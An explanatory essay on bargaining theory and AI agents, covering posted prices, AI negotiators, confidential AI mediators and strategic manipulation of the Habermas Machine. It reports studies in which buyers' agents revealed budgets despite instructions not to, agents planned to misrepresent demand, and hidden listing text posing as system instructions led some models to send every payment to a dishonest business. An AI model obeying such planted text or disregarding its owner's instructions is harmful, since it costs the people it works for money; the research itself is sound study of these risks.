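In Project Deal, the agents settled on $65 for the bike by splitting the difference between an asking price of $75 and an offer of $55. If the seller's agent had asked for $95 and the buyer's agent had still agreed to split the difference, the price would have been $75.

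Economists study a simplified version in which the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. When values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this auction has an equilibrium in which a buyer who values the item at *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12 and a seller who values it at *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4. In this equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer values the item at least 1/4 more than the seller does.

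On a scale from $0 to $100, a seller values an item at $40 and a buyer values it at $60. To get a better price, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they miss a sale that would have created $20 of value.

The auction still captures most of the possible gains, averaging 9/64 compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile sale took place. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no mechanism can do better in equilibrium when values are distributed this way. With other distributions, the share captured can be lower. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the best equilibrium mechanism always achieves at least half of the possible gains if the two values are independent, and that no higher share is guaranteed.

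### Why strategy-proofness leaves only posted prices

Full strategy-proofness rules out even this auction, because the best offer depends on what the other side will ask. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson proved in 1987 that essentially only one kind of mechanism is strategy-proof, a result that *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) explains in plain terms. The mechanism sets a price, possibly at random, regardless of what either person reports, and the two trade if both accept it. The result assumes trade is voluntary and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

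A posted price, like a fixed exchange rate between two goods, is strategy-proof because neither person can change it. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) contains a short proof that for any mechanism that is strategy-proof and voluntary, needs no subsidy, and doesn't use chance, some posted price produces every sale that the mechanism does.

1. Among the reports that lead to a sale, a person's own report can't affect what they pay or receive. Otherwise they would choose whichever report gave them the best price.
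2. Suppose a sale takes place when the seller's value is $20 and the buyer's is $40, and also when the values are $60 and $70.
3. A sale must then take place when the seller's value is $20 and the buyer's is $70. If it didn't, the buyer could report $40 and get the item.
4. In that case the buyer pays the same as if she had reported $40, which is at most $40. The seller receives the same as if he had reported $60, which is at least $60. The mechanism is at least $20 short.
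5. A mechanism without a subsidy therefore can't produce both of the sales in step 2. More generally, no seller who ever sells can have a higher value than any buyer who ever buys. Some price lies between the two groups, and posting it produces all the same sales.

Whenever two agents reach a price that depends on what their owners told them, as in Project Deal, an owner can sometimes gain by lying to their agent. The agents would have to stop bargaining to rule this out completely.

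### What a posted price costs

If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best price to post is 1/2.

| Procedure | When the item changes hands | Expected gains | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale takes place | *b* is greater than *s* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Splitting the difference, in equilibrium | *b* is at least *s* + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | *s* is below 1/2 and *b* is above it | 1/8 | 75% |

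Each procedure allows some sales that the other prevents. A posted price of $50 allows the sale between the seller who values the item at $40 and the buyer who values it at $60, but the auction does not. If the seller values the item at $60 and the buyer values it at $90, the auction produces a sale at $66.67, while the posted price prevents a sale.

McAfee's guarantee of half the gains from trade requires the buyer's and seller's values to come from the same distribution, with the price at its median. When the distributions differ, even the best posted price can capture a much smaller share. In *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved that for independent values, the best posted price always achieves at least 73.8% of the maximum welfare, meaning the item's average value to whoever ends up with it. But that welfare includes the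 value the item already had to the seller. For the gains from trade alone, the guaranteed share depends on how large the potential gains are relative to the item's average value to its seller. It is 54% if they equal that value, 36% if they are a tenth of it, and 26% if they are a hundredth, and it falls towards zero as they shrink further.

Choosing the best price also requires knowing how people's values are distributed, and the operator of a market for second-hand goods may know little about this. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, reviews a procedure that doesn't need this knowledge. A random draw decides whether the buyer or the seller names a price, and the other person accepts or refuses. In equilibrium, this secures at least a quarter of the possible gains from trade, and later work raised the figure to about 37%. No mechanism that simply asks people for their values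 can guarantee any fixed share if its designer doesn't know the distributions. This procedure does better because whoever names the price can use their own knowledge of the market. But that person has to think strategically, so the procedure isn't strategy-proof.

A price cap stays closer to a posted price. The seller can set any price up to the cap, and the buyer then accepts or refuses. The buyer still has no reason to lie, and the seller needs only a rough idea of what the buyer might pay. Anyone who would have traded at the cap can still do so. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018) shows that a suitable cap makes trade more efficient than the posted price it replaces.

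These results cover a single item. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (2017) shows that honesty and efficiency conflict when there are two or more items, even if the prices are fixed in advance.

### When it pays to lie to one's own agent

A good AI agent can exaggerate on its owner's behalf. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five language models. Each agent was given the most its owner would pay or the least they would accept, but not the other side's limit. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its owner's minimum, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. o3 then conceded quickly enough to close 96% of the deals that could benefit both sides, and it captured 77% of the value those deals created.

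The owner of such an agent has little reason to overstate her minimum. The agent already asks for far more, and a false minimum could make it reject a good offer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was a much weaker buyer. It conceded fastest, captured only 24% of the value and completed the fewest deals. Its owner might do better by understating the most she would pay, although the experiment didn't test this.

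Training can change how an agent bargains. After training on examples of negotiations, two smaller models captured about twice as large a share of the value as before but closed fewer deals. A second stage of training, which rewarded successful outcomes, partly reversed both changes. A user who has learned how much to exaggerate to one version of an agent may therefore lose money by telling the same lie after an update.

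#### Stated budgets

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by varying the budget that buyers told their agents. For the same products, agents were given five different budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price. All were instructed to get the lowest price they could, but agents with smaller budgets got larger discounts. The difference between the smallest and largest budgets was almost nine percentage points. Agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price within budget.

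Some of this gap arises because a budget below the retail price rules out any deal without a discount. But that can't explain why some agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller's agent asked about their budget and they revealed it, despite being instructed not to. A buyer with such an agent would have saved money by lying to it and stating a smaller budget. The lie would also have been risky, because an agent with too small a budget should refuse every price that the seller can afford to accept.

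The stronger of the nine models in this test, including o3 and GPT-4.1, never paid more than the retail price. Users may therefore gain less from this lie with newer agents. This fits Dube's result that users gain from lying to a proxy only to the extent that the proxy falls short of the best it could do.

#### Stated patience

An owner can also mislead her agent about how long she is willing to wait. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied nine models from three companies in 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a retailer. Each agent's instructions specified how quickly a deal would lose value with delay. When a deal lost 60% of its value to the buyer and 10% to the seller with each round, buyers got 40% of the total profit on average. When these rates were reversed, buyers got 71%.

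In Liang and Xu's experiment, both agents knew both patience settings, so the results show the effect of announcing one's patience to the other side. They suggest that a company in a hurry might gain by telling its agent that it has plenty of time, but the experiment did not test instructions hidden from the other side. The patience settings explained only about 14% of the variation in how the agents divided the profit, and the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

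In the same study, the retailer's agent knew whether demand for the product was high or low, but the supplier's agent did not. A retailer with high demand can gain by pretending that demand is low, since this makes the product seem less valuable to it. The researchers classified the agents' reasoning and found that agents with high demand planned this pretence in about 14% of their turns on average, compared with about 1% for agents whose demand really was low. But the pretence was rarest when buyers were impatient, where the theory predicts it should be most common, so the agents evidently knew the tactic but had not worked out when it was most useful.

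#### Losses that have nothing to do with lying

The theorems set an upper limit on what honest trade can achieve, and agents may fall short of it because they bargain badly. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, agents reached agreement 99% of the time and captured 95% of the possible profit if delay is ignored. But in 19% of negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side.

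Agents do much worse when they have to negotiate several terms at once. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested them on contracts that also covered terms such as delivery speed, return policies and lease length. The best model scored 42.3 out of 100. Agents usually reached a deal, but they didn't find out which terms mattered more to the other side, so they missed trades that would have helped both. Average scores fell by another 5.7 points when more buyers and sellers joined the market. For contracts like these, better bargaining could add more value than any change to the rules.

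### Persuading and hijacking the other side's agent

People can exploit AI negotiators in three ways. Suppose Ann is selling a bike and would accept $40 for it.

- **Misreporting to her own agent.** Ann says that her minimum is $55, so her agent holds out for more.
- **Persuading the buyer's agent.** Ann's listing falsely claims that the bike has new brakes or that a famous cyclist recommends it.
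- **Hijacking the buyer's agent.** Ann hides text in the listing that the buyer's agent mistakes for an instruction from its owner or from the market.

The theorems on trade apply only to misreporting. They assume that each person knows what the item is worth to them and that each agent works for its owner. A posted price of $50 would remove Ann's reason to lie about her minimum, but a buyer could still pay $50 for a bike with bad brakes. Without a posted price, Ann might gain by overstating her minimum even if nobody could fool or hijack the agents.

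In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion and hijacking in a simulated market. Customers' AI agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, and placed and paid for orders. Some businesses put false credentials, fake reviews or warnings about competitors in their descriptions. Others inserted text disguised as instructions from the system.

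These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although the strongest hidden instructions had some effect on Gemini. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. The two smaller models also sent it more payments when it used false credentials or invented reviews.

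Better models can thus protect people against persuasion and hijacking, at least against the fairly crude attempts in this test. Checking facts also helps against persuasion, but while a market can verify a food hygiene rating or the condition of a bike's brakes, it can't verify the lowest price that Ann would accept. Another problem arises when only the seller knows an item's quality. Fan, Shen and colleagues proved in *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* that if either side can also walk away, a mediator can't keep both sides honest while giving them informative advice that they have reason to follow.

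Businesses in the simulated market could also gain an unfair advantage without deceiving anyone, by replying first. Every model chose the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. A restaurant would have gained more by replying faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices. A market could reduce this advantage by holding all proposals until a deadline and then showing them to the customer's agent together in random order. Some bias might remain, since one of the smaller models also favoured businesses according to their position in a list.

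## A confidential AI mediator between two negotiators

Each trading agent in Project Deal worked for one person, but an AI can also serve both sides of a negotiation by listening to each in private and suggesting a deal. Negotiators often miss terms that would help both of them because they hide what they want. A buyer who needs a web address in time for a product launch won't mention her deadline, since the seller could hold out for more money. She might tell a confidential mediator, but she might also lie to it to get a better deal.

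### Improving a deal after it is struck

In 1985 the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa suggested that people first reach a deal on their own and then let a neutral expert look for a better one. The expert talks to each side separately and drafts a replacement, which takes effect only if both accept it. Raiffa called this a post-settlement settlement.

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested the idea with a language model as the expert. They recruited 344 people online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. The seller played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer played a small business owner. Each pair chatted by text until one person accepted the other's offer, and for the control group that deal was final.

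In the other group, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It had access to the deal and the chat, but not to a person's confidential instructions unless they chose to share them. The model used both interviews to draft a new deal.

Both people accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). Among the 319 participants who reached an agreement and rated it, average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.64 with the mediator and 4.90 without it.

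The proposal kept the original price for 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it for the other two. Every proposal also added other terms, such as a closing date, a payment method or help with transferring the domain. Only 16% of the deals that the same pairs had made on their own included terms like these.

Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention or from hearing the new deal described as a win for both sides, since the control group had neither. The acceptance rate is harder to dismiss, although participants risked nothing by accepting a few extra terms in a fictional sale.

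Earlier software for post-settlement settlements did much worse. Yang and Nyarko cite a study of one system, Inspire, in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. Inspire relied on preferences people entered before negotiating, and pairs had to reopen talks to adopt an improvement. After the first deal, a language model can ask people what they want and write the whole replacement itself.

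### Why disclosure is safer after a deal

Yang and Nyarko's case for honesty depends on timing. Before the price is settled, the seller can use the buyer's deadline against her. Afterwards he can't raise the price without her consent, so she can safely ask for a quick transfer. If the seller was hiding his own wish for a quick sale, he can now admit it too. If the mediator finds nothing better, they keep the deal they have.

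They cite an experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang on auctions in which suppliers compete for a contract. The suppliers knew which location the buyer would like best for a project. When that location was also the cheapest for them, revealing it before the auction could drive down the price, but the winner could reveal it afterwards and keep the savings. Suppliers recommended it 42% of the time before the auction, and winners recommended it 94% of the time afterwards.

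The argument is stronger for disclosing that the buyer is in a hurry than for disclosing how much speed is worth to her. If the new deal can change the price or trade one term for another, admitting how badly she needs a quick transfer may mean she has to give up more to get it. Disclosure is also riskier for people who will negotiate again. Even if the mediator keeps the interviews secret, the seller could infer something about the buyer's deadline from a proposal with an early closing date and use it next time.

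### Exaggerating the cost of a concession

Suppose a buyer and seller have agreed on $2,500 for a domain. The buyer would pay up to $300 for technical help with the transfer, which would take $50 worth of the seller's time. A mediator proposes that the seller help for an extra payment halfway between the seller's stated cost and the buyer's stated value. The buyer states her value honestly.

| Cost the seller states | Extra payment | Seller's true gain | Buyer's gain |
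|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (honest) | $175 | $125 | $125 |
| $250 | $275 | $225 | $25 |
| $350 | No new deal | $0 | $0 |

The first deal protects the buyer from losing money, but it doesn't stop the seller from taking most of the gain. If the seller exaggerates too much, neither of them gains. The technical help is like an item for sale, with a cost known only to one person and a value known only to the other, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies if the possible costs and values overlap. Without a subsidy, the mediator will then miss some worthwhile concessions.

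Yang and Nyarko's mediator almost never changed the price, which leaves little opportunity for this lie. But negotiators can compensate each other through other terms. The seller could claim the transfer is a great burden and ask for free publicity on the buyer's website in return.

The final vote gives nobody a reason to lie, because once the mediator has made its only proposal, each person does best to accept it if they prefer it to the first deal and refuse it otherwise. One of Schummer's strategy-proof rules for dividing objects and money works the same way, with a default that applies unless both people prefer one particular alternative. But people can gain by lying in the interviews, because these determine which alternative they vote on. A mediator could avoid this by offering every pair the same standard package, but it would then miss anything specific to their situation. If the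 mediator made a second proposal after a refusal, people would also have a reason to reject good offers in the hope of better ones.

#### Bargaining with the mediator in mind

People who expect a mediator may change how they negotiate the first deal. The seller could leave out technical help so that he can trade it later. He could also complain in the chat about how long transfers take, knowing that the mediator will read the complaint.

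Yang and Nyarko told the treatment group in advance that an AI would try to improve their deals. These pairs didn't seem to hold terms back. Twelve of the 75 included a term other than price in their first deal, compared with 8 of 83 in the control group. But so few pairs included such terms that the comparison could easily miss a change in behaviour.

The instructions also gave participants little reason to exploit each other. They could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good deal, but the researchers told them they were not competing for it and could both earn it. The researchers recorded which terms people asked for in the interviews, but not whether they told the truth. So the experiment shows that the mediator can help fairly cooperative people, but it doesn't test how well the mediator works when people lie strategically.

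### What a mediator can add in theory

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) examines whether two countries in a dispute will tell a mediator things that they wouldn't tell each other. In the paper's model, the mediator knows only what the countries choose to reveal.

The following numbers fit their main example. Country 1 demands a share of some territory, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Country 1 would win a war with 40% probability, and fighting would cost it the equivalent of 10% of the territory. Country 2's cost is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and only country 2 knows which.

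If country 2's cost is low, it will accept demands of up to 50% of the territory. If its cost is high, it will accept demands of up to 90%. Country 1's best option is to demand 90%, although this leads to war half the time. A mediator could prevent war by finding out country 2's cost and telling country 1. But a high-cost country 2 would then get only 10% of the territory if it was honest and 50% if it claimed its cost was low. It would lie to the mediator for the same reason it would lie to country 1.

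Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. In equilibrium, a mediator can't produce any outcome that the two sides couldn't also reach by talking directly. The theorem has four main conditions:

- Each side's private information concerns only its own costs or preferences.
- The mediator has no other source of information and can't verify what it hears.
- The mediator can't reward or punish anyone.
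- Either side can reject the final settlement.

The harder half of the proof replaces the mediator with a direct conversation.

1. Take any equilibrium with a mediator. By the revelation principle, we can treat the mediator as hearing both sides' true costs and then recommending actions, possibly by lottery.
2. Without the mediator, both sides announce their costs at the same time, along with a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. Neither side can influence this result if the other picks its number at random, so they can use it to run the mediator's lottery themselves.
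3. Both sides follow the recommendation that the lottery gives. If either departs from it, both reject the settlement and go to war.
4. The mediated outcome gave each side at least as much as war would, so neither gains by departing. Honesty was optimal with the mediator, and it still is because the same reports lead to the same outcomes.

The same reasoning seems to apply after a sale, where the first deal takes the place of war. If so, a confidential interview gives two perfectly strategic people no reason to reveal anything they couldn't already have told each other. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this difficulty and rely on the settled price, not just the mediator, to make honesty safer.

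But people may not achieve in practice what the theorem shows they could achieve by talking. In step 3, each side may reject a settlement it prefers to war just because it expects the other side to reject it too, and real negotiators may never come to share that expectation. The model also assumes that everyone already knows all the possible deals. Most of Yang and Nyarko's pairs had agreed only on a price, so GPT-4.1 may have helped mainly by suggesting terms they had overlooked. The experiment can't separate this benefit from the effect of confidentiality.

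Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed data on 688 international crises. Mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended, while other kinds of mediation helped. The theorem may not apply to a mediator with its own information, but a web search wouldn't be enough, because both sides can run the same search.

### Keeping the veto and giving up full efficiency

Raiffa's procedure is individually rational if we treat the first deal as what the negotiators would have without the mediator. Either negotiator can veto the new deal, so neither has to accept one they consider worse. The tradeoff is that the procedure can improve the first deal but isn't guaranteed to find every possible improvement.

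A mediator that needs both negotiators to be honest can't also guarantee an efficient deal that both will accept. By Schummer's theorem, any efficient and strategy-proof way of dividing goods between two people gives everything to one of them, and the other would veto that. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about negotiation procedures that always end in an efficient deal, including those that start from an existing position and improve on it.

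*Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) shows that a mediator can achieve full efficiency if the negotiators don't yet know what a deal is worth to them. Suppose a buyer's value for a service and a seller's cost of providing it are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. The mediator sets a price of $50 and then helps both sides gradually discover their own figures.

1. Each person privately learns whether their figure is at either end of the range. If not, the mediator narrows the range slightly from both ends and they check again.
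2. The first person to discover their figure stops the process and decides whether the sale takes place at $50.

If the buyer's value is $90 and the seller's cost is $70, the buyer learns her value first and buys. The sale is efficient because the service is worth more to her than it costs him. In general, the person whose figure is further from $50 decides, and always makes the efficient choice. Nobody gains by stopping earlier, because they would have to decide before knowing their own figure.

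But the seller in this example loses $20, and he can't veto the sale. He was willing to continue only because he didn't yet know that his cost was $70. Gottardi and Mezzetti prove that a procedure with only one round can't achieve full efficiency, even if the mediator controls what people learn. Their approach suits a lawsuit in which an experienced mediator helps both sides estimate how a trial would turn out. It is less useful when a buyer already knows about her deadline.

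### A mediated refund dispute

In the domain sale, GPT-4.1 had to learn what people wanted through a short conversation. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, instead gave their mediators each side's priorities as numbers. Participants played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the buyer. They argued over the buyer's demand for a refund, the bad reviews the two sides had posted of each other, and whether anyone should apologise.

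Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues. An AI mediated 55 disputes, untrained humans mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. The AI mediator used two versions of GPT-5, a smaller one to decide when to step in and a larger one to write the messages.

| Mediator | Disputes that ended without a deal |
|---|---|
| AI | 47% |
| None | 54% |
| Human | 58% |

These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed most, disputants with an AI mediator tended to score more points in total than those with a human one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

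A seller could gain a lot by misreporting priorities to a mediator that simply maximised total points. The buyer's points below are those Hale and Gratch used, and the honest seller's points are close to the average in the experiment.

| Issue | Buyer | Honest seller | Exaggerating seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 40 | 60 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30 | 20 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 15 | 10 |
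| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15 | 10 |

If the seller is honest about his priorities, this mediator proposes a full refund, the removal of both reviews and apologies from both sides. The seller gets 45 points and the buyer gets 86. If the seller exaggerates how much he cares about the refund, the mediator proposes the same deal without the refund. The seller now gets 85 points by his true priorities, and the buyer gets 29. The buyer may still accept, since walking away would give the buyer no points.

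The experiment can't show whether people would do this. Hale and Gratch calculated each seller's bonus from the priorities that seller had stated, which gave sellers a reason to pursue those priorities but left them no separate true priorities to lie about. A seller trying to earn the most money could even have put all 100 points on something easy to get, such as an apology.

### How to test manipulation

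A better test would assign each participant a private dollar value for every term and pay them according to those values, whatever they told the mediator. Researchers could then measure how much people misreport, how much they gain by it and how much the other side loses. Some pairs should learn about the mediator before negotiating and others only afterwards, to show whether expecting a mediator changes the first deal. Some pairs should get proposals written without using the interviews, to separate the benefit of confidential information from the benefit of good drafting. Few people will work out the best lie in three minutes, so some participants should have an AI assistant to advise them on what to tell the mediator.

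No published study seems to have run such a test with a language model as the mediator. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 14,000 mediations and varied how assertive and cooperative the disputants were, but not how honest they were. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) lists misreported preferences as a subject for future work. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied how much information interacting AI agents received and measured their responses, but the information was truthful.

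The closest test used a simple computer program as the mediator. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had 144 people negotiate in pairs over how to share 100 points. Each person was secretly either strong or weak. If a pair failed to agree, only 70 points remained. A strong person paired with a weak one got all 70, and two people of the same type split them. People could claim to be strong or weak, either directly to each other or in confidence to the program. When the program was used, it recommended a split, which each person could accept or reject.

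In theory, a mediator can help here because one negotiator's strength also affects what the other gets if they fail to agree, so the first condition of Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not hold. The program also discouraged false claims of strength by sometimes making no recommendation.

| | Direct conversation | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Weak people who told the truth, if half of people are strong | 31% | 57% |
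| Weak people who told the truth, if a third are strong | 30% | 64% |
| Pairs that agreed, if half of people are strong | 57% | 55% |
| Pairs that agreed, if a third are strong | 49% | 46% |

Confidentiality made weak people about twice as honest, but pairs did not agree more often. When half the people were strong, theory predicted agreement in 87.5% of cases if everyone was honest and followed the program's advice. The program sometimes recommended an equal split without revealing whether the other person was strong or weak. Accepting was only just worthwhile for a strong person if everyone else was honest, and even a little lying made refusing better. Strong people who had been honest refused more than a third of these offers.

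In another version, participants acted as mediators and could decide when to refuse. Weak people were less honest with them than with the program, and fewer pairs agreed. Yang and Nyarko's mediator made a proposal to every pair that had reached a deal, so people had no reason to fear that an exaggerated claim would end the mediation. An AI mediator designed always to be helpful may find it hard to convince people that it would end the mediation.

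## AI systems that write a group's common statement

A language model can also mediate among more than two people, by reading what each member of a group thinks and drafting a statement that they might all endorse. There are far more than three possible statements, so Gibbard's theorem on game forms applies.

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

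### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other directly.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model, the reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
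4. A voting rule called the Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. People rank these winners themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to produce revised statements in the same way.
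7. People rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the earlier winner.

Steps 3 and 4 are an election among the drafts, held without collecting votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers what people think of the drafts instead of asking them. The machine discards most of the drafts before people can vote for themselves.

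The drafting model samples its text at random, but the impossibility still holds. Opinions have a maximum length, so each person can write only finitely many different ones. Gibbard's 1978 theorem on lotteries therefore applies, and the Habermas Machine is not one of the few kinds of lottery that can be strategy-proof under that theorem.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine with thousands of people in the UK. In one experiment, they trained one member of each of 75 groups to act as a mediator and offered a bonus for every statement that the rest of the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine also wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

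The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers also tested a version of the machine that ignored the critiques, and groups ranked its statements lower.

Agreement within groups also increased. The gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to represent the UK population, produced similar results to the main experiments.

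The researchers then estimated how much weight the statements gave to minority views. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues see this increase as protection against a tyranny of the majority. The critique step may also reward insincere objections, because someone who is happy with the first statement might move the next one closer to her own view by objecting than by agreeing.

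### Manipulating the Schulze rule

The Schulze rule compares every pair of statements by majority vote. If one statement beats all the others, it wins. Otherwise, the rule compares chains of victories, such as B beating C and C beating A. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its weakest victory. B ranks above A if the strongest chain from B to A is stronger than the strongest chain from A to B.

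Suppose nine people rank three statements. Three rank them A, B, C; four rank them B, A, C; and two rank them C, A, B. If all are honest, A beats both others and wins. The four who prefer B can change this by reporting B, C, A.

| Comparison | All honest | Four report B, C, A | Three others also report A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5–4 | 5–4 | 5–4 |
| A against C | 7–2 | 3–6 | 3–6 |
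| B against C | 7–2 | 7–2 | 4–5 |
| Winner | A | B | C |

After the four lie, A still beats B by 5 votes to 4. But there is now a chain of victories from B to A through C, and the weakest victory in it has 6 votes, so B wins. The last column shows what happens if A's three supporters respond by falsely ranking B last. C then beats both A and B, although seven of the nine people honestly rank it last.

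This manipulation requires a group. If only three of the four lie, A and B tie, and if only one does, nothing changes. But a single voter can also manipulate the Schulze rule, and this is the kind of manipulation the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns. In a group of five, the usual size for the Habermas Machine, suppose two people rank the statements A, B, C, and the others rank them B, A, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats each of the other statements by 3 votes to 2, so A wins. If the person with the ranking B, A, C reports B, C, A instead, A and B tie, and she gains whenever the tie is broken in favor of B.

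Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule for a different reason. A language model that writes 16 drafts will often write near-copies, and under some voting rules the copies can change the result. Suppose three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. Under the Borda count, A wins by 3 points to 2. Now add a copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original. B gets 7 points and A gets 6, so B wins. Under the Schulze rule, A still wins because it beats both versions of B by 3 votes to 2. As long as voters rank copies next to each other, adding copies of a statement doesn't help it under this rule.

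### Manipulating the menu

Voters in an ordinary election choose from a fixed list of candidates, but the Habermas Machine writes the candidate statements from what participants say. A participant who exaggerates can therefore change which statements the group chooses from, as well as the result of the vote.

Suppose five residents want to raise a parking charge by £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5. To keep the example simple, the machine drafts only three statements, one proposing the average of what people wrote, one 50p less and one 50p more. If everyone is honest, the drafts propose £2.50, £3 and £3.50, and £3 wins. If the fifth resident writes that she wants £10, the average rises to £4 and the drafts propose £3.50, £4 and £4.50. The three residents who want the smallest increases all prefer £3.50, so it wins. She has moved the result 50p closer to the £5 she wants, even if everyone, including her,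 then ranks the drafts honestly. The vote limits her gain, but it can't restore £3, because no draft proposes it.

In the experiments, the first statements gave minorities weight in proportion to their numbers, which is roughly what an average does, although a real language model doesn't average figures.

People can also change which options the group votes on by leaving things out. Suppose five residents are discussing what to do with an empty building. Two want a library and two want a gym, and all four would rank a centre with room for both second. The fifth would like the centre best and the gym next. Only one of the gym's supporters has thought of the centre. If she mentions it, the machine may draft a statement proposing it, which would beat either alternative by 3 votes to 2. If she keeps quiet, the gym beats the library by 3 votes to 2, and she gets her first choice without writing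 anything false.

The Habermas Machine uses each participant's written opinion both to draft statements and to predict, with a reward model, how that participant will vote. It converts these predictions into rankings before combining them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding up the strength of people's preferences would assume that strength can be compared between people, and could reward anyone who overstates how much they like or dislike a draft. Rankings remove this advantage from the vote, since a first choice counts the same however strongly the voter feels. But they don't remove it from the drafting, because the model that writes the statements receives each opinion in full.

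### Has anyone measured the effect?

The machine's developers have acknowledged the problem. In 2024 they wrote that participants must be "prepared to contribute in good faith". In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that the machine "assumes that individuals sincerely input their preferences", and that some people may learn to manipulate it through repeated use, even without understanding the theory. They called on researchers to attack the system, work out what a rational manipulator would do and look for ways to detect insincere opinions.

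An assessment in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), co-written by one of the machine's developers, also describes the machine as vulnerable to people who misrepresent their opinions and to coordinated groups. It suggests that someone with a very extreme opinion might influence the model more than others do. The rounds of critique might help, because other members can object to a slanted statement, but the assessment also says that the machine's robustness is "not fully tested".

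No published study seems to have measured how much people can gain by misleading the Habermas Machine, or how often they try. The original experiments can't settle either question, because participants were discussing national policies that their statements would not affect, and only the human mediators could earn a bonus for a popular statement. The developers ask whether people would still act in good faith if the political stakes were real.

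High approval ratings wouldn't reveal manipulation either, because the residents who accept a 50p larger parking charge never see the statement they would have got if everyone had been honest. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes the related criticism that the published tests can't show whether a group reasoned its way to common ground or the model found wording acceptable to everyone. If the model is good at finding such wording, it may also find it for a conclusion that one member has shifted.

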